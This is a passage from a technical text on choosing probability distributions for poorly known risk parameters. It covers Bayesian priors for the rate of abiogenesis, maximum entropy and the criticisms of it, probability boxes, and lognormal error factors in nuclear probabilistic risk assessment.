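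Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, modelled the origin of life as a random event with a constant rate of λ per billion years. In their "optimistic" case, life arose within 0.2 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, and had to arise within 3 billion years for humans to exist by now. The likelihood is the chance of the first divided by the chance of the second:

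(1 − e^(−0.2λ)) / (1 − e^(−3λ))

For high rates, this probability is close to 1. For very low rates, it levels off at 0.2/3, or 1/15, because a single rare event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 3 billion years. The data can therefore favour a high rate over a very low one by a factor of at most 15. With more conservative values of 0.8 and 0.9 billion years in place of 0.2 and 3, the factor is only 1.1.

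Spiegel and Turner compared three priors for λ, the rate at which life arises, with an upper limit of 1,000 per billion years. A uniform prior on λ gives only a 0.1% chance that the rate is below 1 per billion years. A uniform prior on 1/λ, the average waiting time, gives a 99.9% chance if the lower limit on λ is 0.001. The data barely changed either distribution. Spiegel and Turner traced an earlier study's conclusion that life is probably common to an implicit prior that was uniform in the probability of life arising within a billion years.

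They preferred a log-uniform prior, since even the order of magnitude of the rate is unknown, and tried three lower limits. With the highest, 0.001, they put the posterior chance of a rate below 1 at about 12%. Integrating their formula numerically gives 9%, and much higher figures for the other two limits:

| Lower limit (per billion years) | Roughly equivalent to life arising | Chance of a rate below 1, before the data | After the data |
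|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | once per 200 stars | 50% | 9% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | once in our galaxy | 79% | 24% |
| 10⁻²² | once in the observable universe | 88% | 38% |

Reducing the lower limit changed the median relatively little, but the value that the rate exceeds with 95% probability fell without bound. A log-uniform prior with an arbitrary lower limit can therefore support a rough central estimate while giving almost no reliable information about how rare life might be.

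Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, added a second unknown rate, for the evolution of intelligence, and tried to remove the arbitrary limits. He required the prior to make the chance of life arising on a rerun of Earth's history equally likely to be above or below 50%. For a log-uniform prior, this determines the upper limit once the lower one is set. But nothing determined the lower limit, and changing it from 0.001 to 0.000001 noticeably changed the results.

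Kipping therefore put the prior on f, the fraction of reruns in which life arises. The density 1/(f(1 − f)), which Jaynes had derived for a probability, is improper and leads to an improper posterior here. He chose the milder 1/√(f(1 − f)), known as the Jeffreys prior, which has a finite total between 0 and 1 and so needs no cut-off. But it gives f only a 0.06% chance of being below one in a million, so someone who takes that possibility seriously has reason to reject the prior.

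Kipping also compared very fast and very slow origins of life without a prior on the rate. The evidence favoured a fast origin by a factor of at least 2.8 based on undisputed microfossils, or 8.7 based on older, disputed traces of carbon. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) raised this factor to 13 after a new study dated the last common ancestor of all life to 4.2 billion years ago. He cautioned that the date might be wrong and that conditions like Earth's might be rare. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects the selection argument altogether and finds a probability above 0.91 for a fast origin, assuming equal prior probabilities.

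The result depends heavily on that assumption. A factor of 13 raises a prior probability of 50% to 93%, but one of 1% to only 12%. Comparing two extreme cases avoids having to choose endpoints, but the analyst still has to decide how plausible each case was beforehand.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, showed that the differing formulas in earlier papers are compatible, because each treats a different part of the evidence as already known. They added a factor for the existence of any observers, 1 − e^(−NλT), where N is the number of habitable planets and T is how long each remains habitable. This factor falls towards zero when λ is well below 1/(NT), so it sets a gradual lower limit on λ that is derived from an argument. Where that limit falls depends on N, which is also uncertain. They concluded that life's early start does not rule out very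 low rates.

### Choosing and recording endpoints

The best reason for an endpoint is an argument that rules out the values beyond it. For example, the IPCC ruled out negative climate sensitivities because they would mean that the planet cools in response to a warming influence, which contradicts what scientists know about Earth's energy balance. The IPCC had a weaker basis for its upper limit of 10°C, which it set partly because many studies had not considered higher values.

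Where no such argument exists, it helps to translate the endpoint into a consequence people can judge, as Spiegel and Turner did with "once in our galaxy". At 200 attempts a year, an attack probability of 0.1 means 20 successes a year, 0.00001 means one success in 500 years, and 0.0000001 means one in 50,000 years. An expert who finds the last figure absurd has given a reason to raise the lower endpoint.

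If values beyond an endpoint are unlikely but possible, the analyst should give them some probability. The blog post *Say a little prior for me* (2009) does this for climate sensitivity. It uses physical arguments to put most of the probability between 0.5 and 6°C but allows for values outside that range.

These soft tails need as much thought as hard limits. Suppose the analyst gives 90% of the probability to a log-uniform range from 0.00001 to 0.1, 5% to one from 0.1 to 1, and 5% to one from 0.0000001 to 0.00001. The 5th and 95th percentiles are still 0.00001 and 0.1, but the mean is 0.029, compared with 0.0163 for the single log-uniform distribution with the same percentiles. Values above 0.1 contribute two thirds of the 0.029. If the decision depends on the mean, the analyst should ask the expert specifically about values above the 95th percentile.

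For each endpoint, the analyst should record its value, whether it is an absolute limit or a percentile, the reason for it, and what evidence would change it. For the attack probability, the entry for the upper endpoint might read: "0.1, 95th percentile; no comparable attack has succeeded more than one time in ten; revise if tests against current defences show a higher rate." A reviewer can check that claim against data, and can see that a model with a hard cut-off at 0.1 wrongly treats the percentile as an absolute limit.

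## Maximum entropy as a rule for choosing a distribution

Infinitely many distributions fit any set of endpoints and percentiles. Under the maximum entropy rule, the analyst chooses the distribution that meets the stated constraints and has the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957, and guides to risk software now offer it to analysts with little data.

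### Entropy and the case for maximising it

If a quantity can take n different values with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one value is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n values are equally likely. A fair die has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79. A die that shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time has an entropy of 1.50.

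A textbook appendix, *The Maximum Entropy Principle*, includes a derivation by G. Wallis that explains the formula. Wallis imagines dividing the total probability into many small, equal pieces and throwing each at random into one of several boxes, which stand for the possible values. The share of pieces in each box gives a distribution. If it conflicts with the available information, he discards it and starts again. With 12 pieces and three boxes, there are 34,650 ways to get four pieces in each box, 132 ways to get ten in the first box and one in each of the others, and only one way to get all 12 in the first. As the number of pieces grows, the logarithm of the number of ways, divided by the number of pieces, approaches the entropy H. The distribution most likely to result from this process is therefore the one with the highest entropy among those that fit the information.

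Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, called the maximum entropy distribution the least biased estimate possible on the given information. A distribution with lower entropy would favour some values over others for reasons not in the evidence. The rule still has defenders, including Williamson (2024), whose *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* extends it to a form of logic in which there may be no unique distribution with the highest entropy.

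The rule can only use information that Jaynes called testable, meaning that one can check unambiguously whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "There is at least a 90% probability that the value exceeds 10" is testable. His example of an untestable statement is that someone was very pleased at the suggestion that the value might exceed 100. An expert's remark that a risk is "probably quite low" is also untestable until the expert gives a percentile or an average.

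### The general solution

Suppose the analyst knows the averages F₁ to Fₘ of certain functions of the quantity, f₁(x) to fₘ(x). For example, if f₁(x) = x, then F₁ is the mean. The method of Lagrange multipliers finds the distribution with the highest entropy:

1. Add a term to the entropy for each constraint, multiplied by an unknown number (a Lagrange multiplier): L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + Σₖ λₖ(Σᵢ pᵢ fₖ(xᵢ) − Fₖ). The added terms are zero whenever the probabilities sum to 1 and the averages are correct.
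2. Set the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢ to zero: −ln pᵢ − 1 + α + Σₖ λₖ fₖ(xᵢ) = 0.
3. Solve for pᵢ, which gives pᵢ = exp(λ₁f₁(xᵢ) + … + λₘfₘ(xᵢ))/Z. The constant Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible values, and makes the probabilities sum to 1.
4. Choose the multipliers λₖ that produce the required averages. They satisfy Fₖ = ∂ ln Z/∂λₖ.

For a continuous quantity, a density p(x) replaces the probabilities and integrals replace the sums. If the quantity is positive and its mean is μ, the density is proportional to e^(λx). Its integral is finite only if λ is negative, and then Z = −1/λ. The mean is also −1/λ, so λ = −1/μ and the density is (1/μ)e^(−x/μ), an exponential distribution. The same method gives the other results below.

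| What the analyst knows | Distribution with the highest entropy | Form of the density |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints a and b | Uniform | constant |
| Quantity is positive; its mean | Exponential | e^(λx), with λ negative |
| Endpoints and mean | Exponential cut off at the endpoints | e^(λx) between a and b |
| Mean and variance | Normal | e^(λ₁x + λ₂x²) |
| Quantity is positive; mean and variance of its logarithm | Lognormal | e^(λ₁ ln x + λ₂(ln x)²) |
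| Endpoints and some quantiles | Piecewise uniform | constant between neighbouring quantiles |

The general solution applies to quantile constraints because the probability of being below a value q is the average of a function that equals 1 below q and 0 above it. The exponent therefore changes only at the quantiles, so the density is flat between them.

Some constraints have no maximum entropy distribution. If an analyst knows only the mean of a quantity that could be any real number, or gives quantiles but no upper endpoint, the entropy can increase without limit as the probability spreads out.

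Vose Software's *Maximum entropy formalism* has a similar table for risk analysts, but it lists a Poisson distribution for a discrete quantity with a known mean. For a count that can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, the formula above instead gives a geometric distribution, whose probabilities fall by the same ratio at each step. If the mean is ten, the chance of a count above 20 is 13.5% under the geometric distribution and 0.16% under the Poisson.

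### An example with quantiles

Suppose an expert puts the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a quantity at 1, 10 and 100, and the analyst sets the endpoints at 0 and 1,000. Maximum entropy gives a flat density in each of four intervals:

| Interval | Probability | Average within the interval | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 1 to 10 | 45% | 5.5 | 2.475 |
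| 10 to 100 | 45% | 55 | 24.75 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 550 | 27.5 |

The mean is 54.75, and half of it comes from the top 5% of the probability. If the analyst raises the upper endpoint to 10,000, the average within the top interval becomes 5,050 and the mean rises to about 280, with 90% of it coming from that interval. The mean has grown about fivefold without any change in the expert's three answers, because the analyst changed an endpoint that the expert may never have considered.

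The shape of the density is also hard to believe. With an upper endpoint of 1,000, the density just above 100 is one ninetieth of the density just below it. Few experts would expect a sudden drop at exactly the percentile an interviewer happened to ask about. The drop occurs because the rule spreads probability as evenly as possible within each interval and does not require the density to be smooth.

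### An example with a mean

If the quantity is a probability between 0 and 1, and the analyst knows only that its mean is 0.01, the highest-entropy distribution is an exponential cut off at 1. The cut-off makes almost no difference, so the 99.9th percentile is about 0.01 × ln 1,000, or 0.07.

A lognormal distribution with the same mean and an error factor of 10 (the 95th percentile divided by the median) has a 99.9th percentile of 0.28, four times that of the exponential distribution. The chance that the probability exceeds 0.1 is about 1 in 22,000 with the exponential and 1 in 105 with the lognormal.

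The distribution that assumes least in Jaynes's sense is not the most cautious one. If the mean is fixed, the analyst has to offset any probability on very high values by putting more on very low ones, and this concentration near zero reduces the entropy. An exponential distribution avoids that concentration by having a thin upper tail. An analyst who is worried about the upper tail has information, or at least a suspicion, beyond the mean.

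### Dependence on the scale

The exponential distribution in this example has an entropy of −3.61, compared with −3.83 for the lognormal. If the analyst works with the logarithm of the probability instead, the exponential's entropy is 1.58 and the lognormal's is 1.76, so the lognormal now has the higher entropy even though neither distribution has changed.

The reason is that the continuous formula, H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx, depends on the density, which changes when the scale is stretched. For a positive quantity, the entropy of ln x equals the entropy of x minus the average of ln x, so maximising entropy on the logarithmic scale favours lower values. A change of units, such as from kilograms to grams, adds the same constant to the entropy of every distribution and so doesn't affect the choice. But if only the two endpoints are known, maximum entropy gives a uniform distribution when the analyst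 works with x and a log-uniform one when the analyst works with ln x, which is the same problem as in the cube factory example.

Jaynes pointed out that nobody had derived the continuous formula, which simply replaces the sum in the discrete one with an integral. He instead started with a discrete set of points and let them become more and more closely packed. The result includes a function m(x), which is proportional to how densely the points are packed around x:

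H = −∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx

This is relative entropy, and m(x) is the base measure. Changing the scale multiplies p(x) and m(x) by the same factor, so their ratio and the entropy stay the same. The general solution becomes

p(x) = m(x) exp(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x))/Z

The repair makes the answer consistent, but the analyst now has to choose m(x). If only the endpoints are known, there are no exponential terms and p(x) is proportional to m(x). A flat base measure then gives a uniform distribution, and one proportional to 1/x gives a log-uniform distribution. Maximum entropy therefore can't settle which of the two to use, because the analyst has to make that choice before applying it. Jaynes recognised this, and called it the same ambiguity that had always plagued Bayesian statistics. He proposed deriving the base measure from a symmetry of the problem, such as ignorance of scale, but the result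 is only as convincing as the case for that symmetry.

The base measure can matter as much as the constraint. These distributions all have a mean of 0.01:

| Distribution of a probability θ | Median | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Chance above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, flat base measure | 0.0069 | 0.030 | 0.07 | 0.005% |
| Maximum entropy, base measure 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | 0.0045 | 0.038 | 0.11 | 0.16% |
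| Maximum entropy, base measure 1/θ from 0.00001 to 1 | 0.0007 | 0.054 | 0.28 | 1.9% |
| Lognormal, error factor 10 | 0.0038 | 0.038 | 0.28 | 1.0% |

With a 1/θ base measure, the 99.9th percentile is as high as the lognormal's. The base measure 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) is the Jeffreys prior, and nuclear analysts call the resulting distribution a constrained noninformative prior.

In the quantile example, a 1/x base measure makes the distribution log-uniform within each interval and requires a positive lower endpoint. With a lower endpoint of 0.1, the mean is 39 if the upper endpoint is 1,000 and 127 if it is 10,000, compared with 55 and 280 for a flat base measure.

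Some results depend less on the base measure. If the constraints are the mean and variance of the logarithm, the maximum entropy distribution is lognormal whether the base measure is flat or 1/x, because switching between them only changes the coefficient λ₁ in the term λ₁ ln x. A Poisson distribution for a count n also maximizes entropy, but relative to a base measure of 1/n!, which Vose Software's table omits.

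### Where the constraints come from

In physics, the constraint is often the average energy of an enormous number of particles, which an experimenter can measure very precisely. A risk analyst with no data has no such average. An expert may offer 0.01 as a "best guess" for a probability without saying whether it is a mean, a median or a most likely value. If it is the median, maximum entropy with endpoints of 0 and 1 and a flat base measure spreads half the probability evenly between 0.01 and 1, so the mean is 0.255 instead of 0.01.

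Even when data exist, the analyst has to decide how to turn them into a constraint. The usual rule sets the mean of the distribution equal to the average of the observations. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, found Jaynes's justification for this rule unsatisfactory and noted that other ways of constructing constraints from the same data lead to very different distributions.

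Suppose the records contain three losses with an average of $2 million. If an analyst treats $2 million as the exact mean, maximum entropy gives an exponential distribution with a 99.9th percentile of $13.8 million. The analyst could instead keep the exponential form but treat the mean as unknown, with a 1/μ prior updated on the three records. The 99.9th percentile for the next loss is then $54 million, because three records leave the mean very uncertain. With ten records averaging $2 million, it is about $20 million.

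Constraining the mean to a range is not a good solution. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, observed that no finite amount of evidence can fix an expected value exactly, and considered constraining the mean to lie between two limits. If the mean of the unconstrained distribution falls between those limits, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, the chosen distribution's mean equals the limit closer to the unconstrained mean. For a probability with a flat base measure, the unconstrained mean is 0.5, so an expert who says the mean is between 0.005 and 0.02 gets the same distribution as one who says it is exactly 0.02.

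Jaynes answered objections about missing information by saying that the user is responsible for including everything relevant, as in any probability calculation. He also proved that if an experiment is repeated many times and the analyst has included every constraint that affects it, the maximum entropy probabilities equal the frequencies that can arise in the most ways. Persistent disagreement with the results shows that a constraint is missing, so Jaynes considered the rule most useful when its predictions fail. For example, the physicist J. Willard Gibbs's maximum entropy calculations gave the wrong heat capacities around 1900, and the missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, a central fact of quantum theory.

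An analyst estimating the chance of a new type of attack rarely has repeated results that could reveal such a failure. Jaynes also acknowledged that the rule gives reliable predictions only for quantities on which it produces a sharply peaked distribution. In the physics of gases, the typical relative width of these distributions is about 10⁻¹². A poorly constrained risk parameter has a wide distribution, so the rule's success in physics is little reason to trust the tail percentiles it produces in a risk model.

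### The conflict with Bayesian updating

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy conflicts with the ordinary rules of probability. For example, if nothing else is known about a three-sided die numbered 1, 2 and 3, maximum entropy gives each side a probability of 1/3. If the analyst then learns that the expected score is 2.5, the probabilities become about 12%, 27% and 62%. If the expected score is 1.5, they become 62%, 27% and 12%. The middle side's probability falls below 1/3 unless the expected score is exactly 2.

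Under Bayesian updating, a probability before learning something must equal the average of the possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. If the probability of the middle side can never rise above 1/3, that average can equal 1/3 only if there is no chance that the probability will fall. The analyst would therefore have to be certain in advance that the expected score is exactly 2, despite supposedly knowing nothing about the die.

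In *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni (1972) replied that there is no inconsistency, because "the expected value is the middle one" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" mean the same thing and so lead to the same distribution. Friedman answered that the two statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts maximum entropy. Someone who has measured the average score and found it to be 2 has information that someone who has never seen the die lacks. He added that Tribus and Motroni's graph for a system with seven states showed that the middle state's probability could only stay the same or fall.

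Another defender, Art Hobson, accepted the conclusion and argued that it was reasonable. Shimony (1973) responded in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* with the example of an ordinary die whose centre of mass could be anywhere inside it. Almost every position away from the centre makes some faces more likely than others. To be certain that the long-run average will be 3.5, one would have to assign a total probability of zero to all the positions that change this average, which is a strange way to represent ignorance.

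Their disagreement also affects how analysts model dependence. Jaynes showed that if the only information about a series of attempts is the expected number of successes, maximum entropy makes the attempts independent. He regarded this as a strength, since assuming a correlation would add information the analyst doesn't have. Shimony objected that a lack of information about a link between attempts doesn't rule one out. In the first section's example, more than 15 successes were about nine times as likely when all 200 attempts shared one unknown success rate as when they were independent. An analyst who applied maximum entropy to the expected total would get the lower probability without any evidence of independence.

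The conflict doesn't arise when the analyst learns the probability of an event instead of an expected score. If side 1 of the three-sided die has probability q, the other two sides each get (1 − q)/2. Their probabilities can be above or below 1/3, and if the expected value of q is 1/3, so is theirs. A quantile also fixes the probability of an event, which is a reason to ask experts for quantiles instead of means.

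If maximum entropy is used at all, it is sensible to use it to construct a distribution from an expert's stated judgements, and then to update that distribution with observations using Bayes' theorem. Jaynes did this in an example about the position of an impurity in a crystal. This approach doesn't answer Friedman and Shimony's objection, but it avoids treating the average of a few observations as an exact constraint.

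### Using bounds instead of one distribution

Ferson and colleagues object that using a uniform distribution between two endpoints does more than express ignorance, because it assumes that unknown probabilities are equal.

They instead propose bounds that form a probability box, a pair of curves that enclose every cumulative distribution consistent with the information. When only the minimum and maximum are known, the box is a rectangle that spans that range horizontally and 0 to 1 vertically, and the cumulative curve of the uniform distribution is its diagonal.

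More information, such as the mean, makes the box smaller. For a value x below the mean, the probability p of being at or below x is largest when that probability sits at x and the rest sits at the maximum, where it does the most to raise the average. Then px + (1 − p)max = mean, so p = (max − mean)/(max − x). For x above the mean, similar reasoning shows that the cumulative probability is at least (x − mean)/(x − min).

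If a probability has a mean of 0.01, its chance of exceeding 0.1 could therefore be anything from zero to 10%. Its 99.9th percentile could be anywhere from 0.009 to 1. It equals 1 if, for example, the probability has a 1% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0. Maximum entropy gives 0.07, which is one value in this range, and almost all of its apparent precision comes from the rule and the base measure.

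Known quantiles fix points that every possible cumulative distribution curve must pass through. In the earlier example with percentiles of 1, 10 and 100 and endpoints of 0 and 1,000, the mean is lowest when all the probability in each interval is at its lower end and highest when it is all at the upper end. The possible means range from 9.95 to 99.55, and maximum entropy with a flat base measure gives a mean at the midpoint of that range. Raising the upper endpoint to 10,000 raises the highest possible mean to about 550.

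Ferson and colleagues demonstrated the method on a sum of four independent quantities:

- A is lognormal, with a mean between 0.5 and 0.6 and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.1. Its box encloses the four lognormal distributions at the extremes of those ranges.
- B lies between 0 and 0.4, and has a single peak at 0.3.
- C lies between 0 and 1, and the analyst has six observations: 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8. Its box is a 95% confidence band around the cumulative curve of these data.
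- D is uniform between 0 and 1.

To add two boxes, a computer divides their boundary curves into small steps of probability, adds every step from one quantity to every step from the other, and sorts the results. The mean of the total was between 1.4 and 2.3, and the total itself was between about 0.5 and 3. Extreme totals could be much more likely than a calculation with maximum entropy inputs suggested, although they need not be. Ferson and colleagues were surprised by how little uncertainty the result had, given how loosely they had specified the inputs. The bounds depend on the confidence band for C containing the true distribution, which a 95% band sometimes fails to do.

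Ferson and colleagues also present the case for maximum entropy fairly. Its defenders claim that the chosen distribution is the best way to represent someone's ignorance, not that it describes real variability. Ferson and colleagues accept that it may be the best single distribution for this purpose, but deny that a single distribution can represent ignorance fully.

A probability box treats every distribution inside it as equally admissible, so an expert who finds some of them absurd has to add a constraint to exclude them. The algorithms described for it can assume independence or make no assumption about dependence, but they can't use a known correlation. If a quantity appears more than once in a formula, the bounds may be wider than necessary.

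For an analyst who needs a simulation or an expected loss, the box is a good check on a distribution chosen by another method. In the quantile example with an upper endpoint of 1,000, suppose a safeguard is worth buying only if the mean exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 5, the safeguard is worth buying under every distribution that fits, and if it is 200, under none. If it is 50, the answer depends on how the probability is arranged within the intervals, and the analyst needs a reason for that arrangement other than that it has the highest entropy.

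## Lognormal distributions and error factors in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers often describe a poorly known failure rate with a lognormal distribution, specified by a median and an error factor. The convention dates from the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The study combined the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident. It was the first major application of probabilistic risk assessment, according to the NRC's *PRA Procedures Guide*.

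### How the Reactor Safety Study set its ranges

The Reactor Safety Study used an hourly failure rate for equipment that has to keep running, and a failure probability per demand for equipment that has to start or change state. NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes how the analysts obtained these figures. They collected values from military, space, industrial and nuclear sources, plotted them for each type of component, and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points. They relied on their own experience to decide how much weight to give each point. They then used the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which has two parameters and so is determined by two percentiles.

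Plant operators had kept few records suitable for statistics. For 1972, the analysts found 17 plants that had operated all year and counted 303 relevant failures among about 700 reported failures and anomalies. They divided the failures by the estimated number of components and the hours or tests involved. Where such figures were available, the analysts relied mainly on them to set and check the ranges.

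NRC gave several reasons for using distributions instead of single values. The results had to apply to 100 reactors, so the inputs needed to reflect differences between plants. The data were also very uncertain, and the study needed results accurate only to about an order of magnitude. Ranges let the analysts use data from equipment and conditions that didn't exactly match those in a reactor. The distributions therefore mixed variability between plants with epistemic uncertainty.

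The NRC put its argument for the lognormal shape in a separate appendix. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring favour the lognormal for failure rates because it excludes negative values and has a long upper tail. They also cite earlier research that found it appropriate for simple components with a single way of failing.

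Most of the study's ranges spanned one or two orders of magnitude. For emergency diesel generators, the probability of failing to start ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 per demand, and the rate of failing while running ranged from 0.0003 to 0.03 per hour. The analysts set the upper end of the running failure range 30 times higher than the highest rate in the industrial sources, which was 0.001 per hour.

### From a range to a lognormal distribution

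If X is lognormal, ln X has a normal distribution with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median of X is e^μ. A normal distribution has 5% of its probability more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean and 5% the same distance below, so the 95th percentile of X is e^(μ + 1.645σ) and the 5th is e^(μ − 1.645σ). The error factor (EF) is the 95th percentile divided by the median:

EF = 95th/median = median/5th = √(95th/5th) = e^(1.645σ)

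Taking logarithms gives σ = ln(EF)/1.645. An error factor of 1 means that the value is known exactly.

To find the mean, write X as e^(μ + σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable with density proportional to e^(−z²/2). Averaging e^(σz) over this density involves the exponent σz − z²/2, which equals σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2. The second term is the exponent of another normal density, which integrates to the same total as the original, so the average is e^(σ²/2). Therefore:

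mean/median = e^(σ²/2)

For a diesel generator's failure to start, the median is √(0.01 × 0.1), or 0.032, and the error factor is √10, or 3.2. The mean is 0.040. For failure while running, the median is 0.003 per hour, the error factor is 10 and the mean is 0.008 per hour.

| Error factor | σ | Mean/median | Chance of exceeding the mean | Share of the mean from the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 37% | 16% |
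| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 24% | 40% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 15% | 66% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 8% | 88% |

The mean exceeds the 95th percentile when σ²/2 is greater than 1.645σ, which happens when the error factor is above about 224. An analyst who reports the mean of such a distribution reports a value that the quantity has less than a 5% chance of exceeding.

The study's analysts rounded the ends of their ranges to the nearest half power of ten, so most values began with a 1 or a 3. Rounding could move each end by a factor of up to 1.8. An error factor of 10 could have been from 5.6 to 18 before rounding, which corresponds to a mean between 1.7 and 4.6 times the median.

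NRC also reported that it made little difference if the ranges actually covered 85% or 95% of the probability instead of 90%. For a range of two orders of magnitude, the mean is 3.6 times the median if the range covers 85%, 2.7 times if it covers 90%, and 2.0 times if it covers 95%. Those differences are small for a study that aimed for order-of-magnitude accuracy. They would matter more to someone comparing the mean with a strict safety limit.

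### Probabilities above 1

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, which is a problem when the input is a probability. If the median is 0.1 and the error factor is 10, the 95th percentile is 1, so the distribution assigns a 5% chance to impossible values above 1.

For a lognormal with a median of 0.1 and an error factor of 10, the mean depends on how the analyst handles sampled probabilities above 1. It is 0.27 if the simulation keeps them, 0.21 if it replaces them with 1, and 0.17 if it discards them and draws again. A better option is to put a normal distribution on the log-odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. With the same median and an error factor of 10 on the odds instead of the probability, the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 0.011 and 0.53. When the median is 0.001 or less, a lognormal with an error factor of 10 gives almost no probability to values above 1,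 so using it causes little error.

### Choosing an error factor without data

Ranges of one and two orders of magnitude correspond to error factors of about 3 and 10, which have remained customary for components. For human errors, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) gives general guidelines based on the task and the estimated probability. For routine, step-by-step procedures, it suggests an error factor of 10 for probabilities below 0.001, 3 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 5 for those above 0.01. Large error probabilities can cause the problem described above. For example, a median of 0.25 and an error factor of 5 give a 95th percentile of 1.25.

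Britton and colleagues describe a common procedure in aerospace work. The analyst takes a failure rate from a database or a contractor's report, adjusts it for the operating environment if necessary, and picks an error factor, choosing a larger one when the source is less applicable to the component.

The analyst must also decide whether the published figure is the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely value) of the new distribution. Britton and colleagues compared the options for a rate of 50 failures per million hours:

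| What the figure of 50 represents | Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 40 | 50 | 120 |
| Mean | 9 | 20 | 50 | 184 |
| Median | 3 | 50 | 62 | 150 |
| Median | 9 | 50 | 122 | 450 |
| Mode | 3 | 78 | 98 | 234 |
| Mode | 9 | 298 | 727 | 2,680 |

Aerospace analysts typically keep the mean fixed, often without a strong reason. Increasing the error factor then shifts most of the distribution towards lower rates, so less knowledge about a component can make it look safer. Even the 95th percentile, which equals the mean multiplied by e^(1.645σ − σ²/2), eventually falls. It peaks at 3.9 times the mean when the error factor is 15, and is only twice the mean when the error factor is 100.

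Britton and colleagues recommend fixing the median instead, and call this choice neutral with respect to risk. Risk measured by the median stays the same when the error factor rises from 3 to 9, but the mean nearly doubles, from 62 to 122. In a hypothetical choice between an established design and a redundant one with less reliable parts, they found that the preferred design depended on which measure they held fixed.

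The origin of the figure is a better guide than a general rule to whether it is a mean or a median. A rate calculated by dividing total failures by total operating hours averages over good and bad plants, so it is closer to a mean. An engineer's estimate of a typical component's rate is closer to a median. Britton and colleagues also advise plotting the resulting distribution and asking engineers whether it is credible, since many engineers know the symmetric normal curve but have little experience with skewed ones.

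### Components that share an uncertain rate

Safety systems often have two identical components, such as pumps, so that one can work if the other fails. Suppose the failure probability p of this type of pump is uncertain, and each pump fails independently once p is known. The chance that both fail is p², and the mean of p² is larger than the square of the mean of p.

For example, if p is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, its mean is 5%, and squaring that gives 0.25%. But both pumps are of the same type, so they have the same p. The mean chance that both fail is therefore the average of the two squares, 0.01% and 0.81%, which is 0.41%.

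For a lognormal p with median m, the mean of p² is m²e^(2σ²), and the square of the mean is m²e^(σ²). The first is larger by a factor of e^(σ²), which is the square of the mean-to-median ratio. This factor is 7.1 when the error factor is 10.

| Error factor | Mean of p² divided by the square of the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 72 |

For three identical components, the factor is e^(3σ²), or about 360 when the error factor is 10. These formulas assume that the median is low enough that values above 1 are negligible.

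In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst should therefore draw p once per run and use it for both pumps. Suppose p has a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 10. With separate draws, the mean chance that both pumps fail is about 7 in a million and the 95th percentile is 26 in a million. With a shared draw, the mean is 50 in a million and the 95th percentile is 100 in a million. The median chance that both fail is one in a million either way, so checking it would not reveal that the analyst had wrongly used separate draws.

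Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It differs from a common-cause failure, in which a single event such as a maintenance error disables both pumps. The state-of-knowledge correlation disappears once p is known exactly, but common-cause failures can still happen, and the model needs to account for them separately.

The correlation also applies when a distribution describes variability between plants, as in the Reactor Safety Study, because two pumps at a poorly maintained plant are both likely to have high failure rates. If the components are merely similar, the analyst can use a partial correlation. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of their failure probabilities reduces the factor of 7.1 to 2.7. For a system that fails if either component does, a shared failure rate barely changes the mean, because the system's chance of failure is close to the sum of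 the two probabilities.

### Widening the early ranges

In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities. The group still strongly recommended wider use of the study's methods, as the NRC notes. The group's criticism concerned the final results, which also depended on the model's structure, so it doesn't show that every component's range was too narrow.

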